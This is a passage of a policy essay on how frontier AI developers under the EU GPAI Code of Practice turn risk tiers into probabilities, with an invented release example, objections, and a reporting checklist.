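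Signatories must also justify how their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and ways around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company can hardly justify its tiers without some idea of how likely harm is at each one, so Measure 4.1 in effect requires a conversion, even though Measure 3.4 allows the answer to be in words.

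If the risk isn't acceptable, signatories can't proceed until they have reduced it to an acceptable level, for example by restricting access or adding safeguards, and assessed it again. They report to the Commission's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. Arab48 reported that the Commission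 was still reviewing replies in October. There seems to have been no ruling yet on what counts as an adequate risk estimate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets a different part of the Code, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

Marginal-risk clauses affect the numbers, and the AI Office will let companies rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This should make it harder for a developer to excuse a dangerous model by arguing that rival models are just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues had warned that each company might behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to do the same.

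Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies still partly set their own criteria for what is safe and don't have to disclose that these criteria are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is somewhat overstated for signatories to the Code, who must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed. But the Code commits them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so the public may never see the explanation.

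### One model under six rules

In an invented example, a developer must decide whether to release a model that could help attackers. The limit is a 1% chance per year that the model leads to a cyberattack doing at least $200 billion of damage. The developer's median estimate of that chance is 0.4%, with a 90% range from 0.04% to 4%.

The developer is 95% confident that the risk is at most 4%, the top of the range. The worst-case formula for partial confidence then gives an upper bound of 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 100%, or 8.8%.

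| Rule | Figure used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release if the best estimate is below 1% | 0.4% | Release |
| Release if the mean is below 1% | 1.1% | Don't release |
| Release if the whole 90% range is below 1% | 4% | Don't release |
| Release if the conservative bound is below 1% | 8.8% | Don't release |
| ALARP with limits of 0.01% and 1%, using the best estimate | 0.4% | Release only when further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth |
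| Refer the decision to the board if any of the range is above 1% | 4% | The board decides |

The first two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same beliefs. If the range follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 26% chance that the true risk is over the limit, and the highest values raise the mean to 1.07%. The mean is again the better figure for the decision, but it is sensitive to the range. If the range ran from 0.05% to 3.2% instead, the mean would be 0.89% and the developer could release the model.

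The safety margin in the EU's Code could change the first verdict too. If similar estimates had turned out too low by a factor of three in the past, the developer would raise its estimate from 0.4% to 1.2%, which is over the limit.

To pass the third rule, the developer could add safeguards that cut the risk slightly more than fourfold, or do research that narrowed the range to within a factor of two of the best estimate. Safeguards alone can't satisfy the fourth rule, because the 5% doubt keeps the bound at 5% or more. The developer would need much stronger evidence, such as 99.5% confidence that the risk is at most 0.5%. A regulator that adopted this rule would in effect ban such models until someone could supply such evidence, and it ought to say so.

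Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. By the same reasoning, the mean may be enough for a trial with a few vetted users, since the developer can withdraw access. It can't take back published weights, so the top of the range is a better test for those. The developer should choose between the mean and the top of the range when it sets the limit, because in this case it could get whichever verdict it wanted by choosing afterwards.

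### The case against converting

Opponents of conversion can say that a figure such as 1.07% looks like a measurement but is mostly judgment. A board that sees an estimate of 0.4% and a limit of 1% may stop asking questions, although the evidence is barely precise enough to distinguish them. Supporters reply that developers can round the figure and publish the range, and that calling a risk "unlikely" hides the uncertainty without reducing it. This is a good reply if the range is always quoted with the estimate, but people tend to repeat the estimate alone.

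A more serious worry is that developers will choose figures that produce the decision they want. Suppose an unbiased estimate is 1.2%, the product of five factors. If the developer lowers each factor by a fifth, the result is 0.39%, and a reviewer would probably accept each change because it is small. Setting the limit in advance doesn't prevent this, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it gives companies more reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators verify the figures, or that different people estimate each step so that nobody can control the result. With separate estimators, someone still has to check how the steps depend on one another.

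Developers can also skew a tier rating by judging that a model falls just short of Critical. A reviewer who has the five factors can at least compare them with outside evidence.

Some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify. Nobody can give a well-founded probability for a method of attack that no one has thought of. A developer deciding whether to release a model still has to judge whether the risk is low enough, even without a number. If a release is worth $5 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of causing the disaster is below 1%. But having to decide doesn't make an estimate of that chance any more accurate. A release also doesn't show that the developer believes the chance is below 1%, since the developer might be ignoring costs that fall on other people.

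The last objection, that conversion is unnecessary because tiers already trigger safeguards, holds only for a developer that never has to choose between protections or decide whether the strongest one is enough. Koessler and colleagues point out that measuring different risks in the same units helps companies divide safety resources consistently, but concede that this requires only estimates, not limits.

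Even poor estimates also reveal disagreements between people who use the same label. These replies justify estimating a probability and arguing about it, but not releasing a model based on that probability alone.

### A reporting checklist

Outsiders can test a developer's decision only if they know how it arrived at the figure. For the invented model above, a complete entry might look like this:

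| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one cyberattack that does $200 billion or more of damage and would have failed without the model |
| Period | Twelve months from the release date |
| Safeguards and access | Public access to a named model version, with classifiers and account monitoring; theft of the weights assessed separately |
| Anchor points | Expert estimates at three test results, with the date, the wording of the question and every individual answer |
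| Fitting method | Straight lines between anchor points in log-odds, plus the result from a second method |
| Estimate and range | Median 0.4%, mean 1.1%, 90% range 0.04% to 4% |
| Conservative bound | 8.8%, based on 95% confidence that the risk is at most 4% |
| Untested assumptions | The number of capable attackers; how often they would switch to another model; how much rarer the largest losses are than ordinary ones |
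| Limit and decision rule | Mean below 1% a year, with the date when the developer chose the rule and the name of whoever can overrule it |
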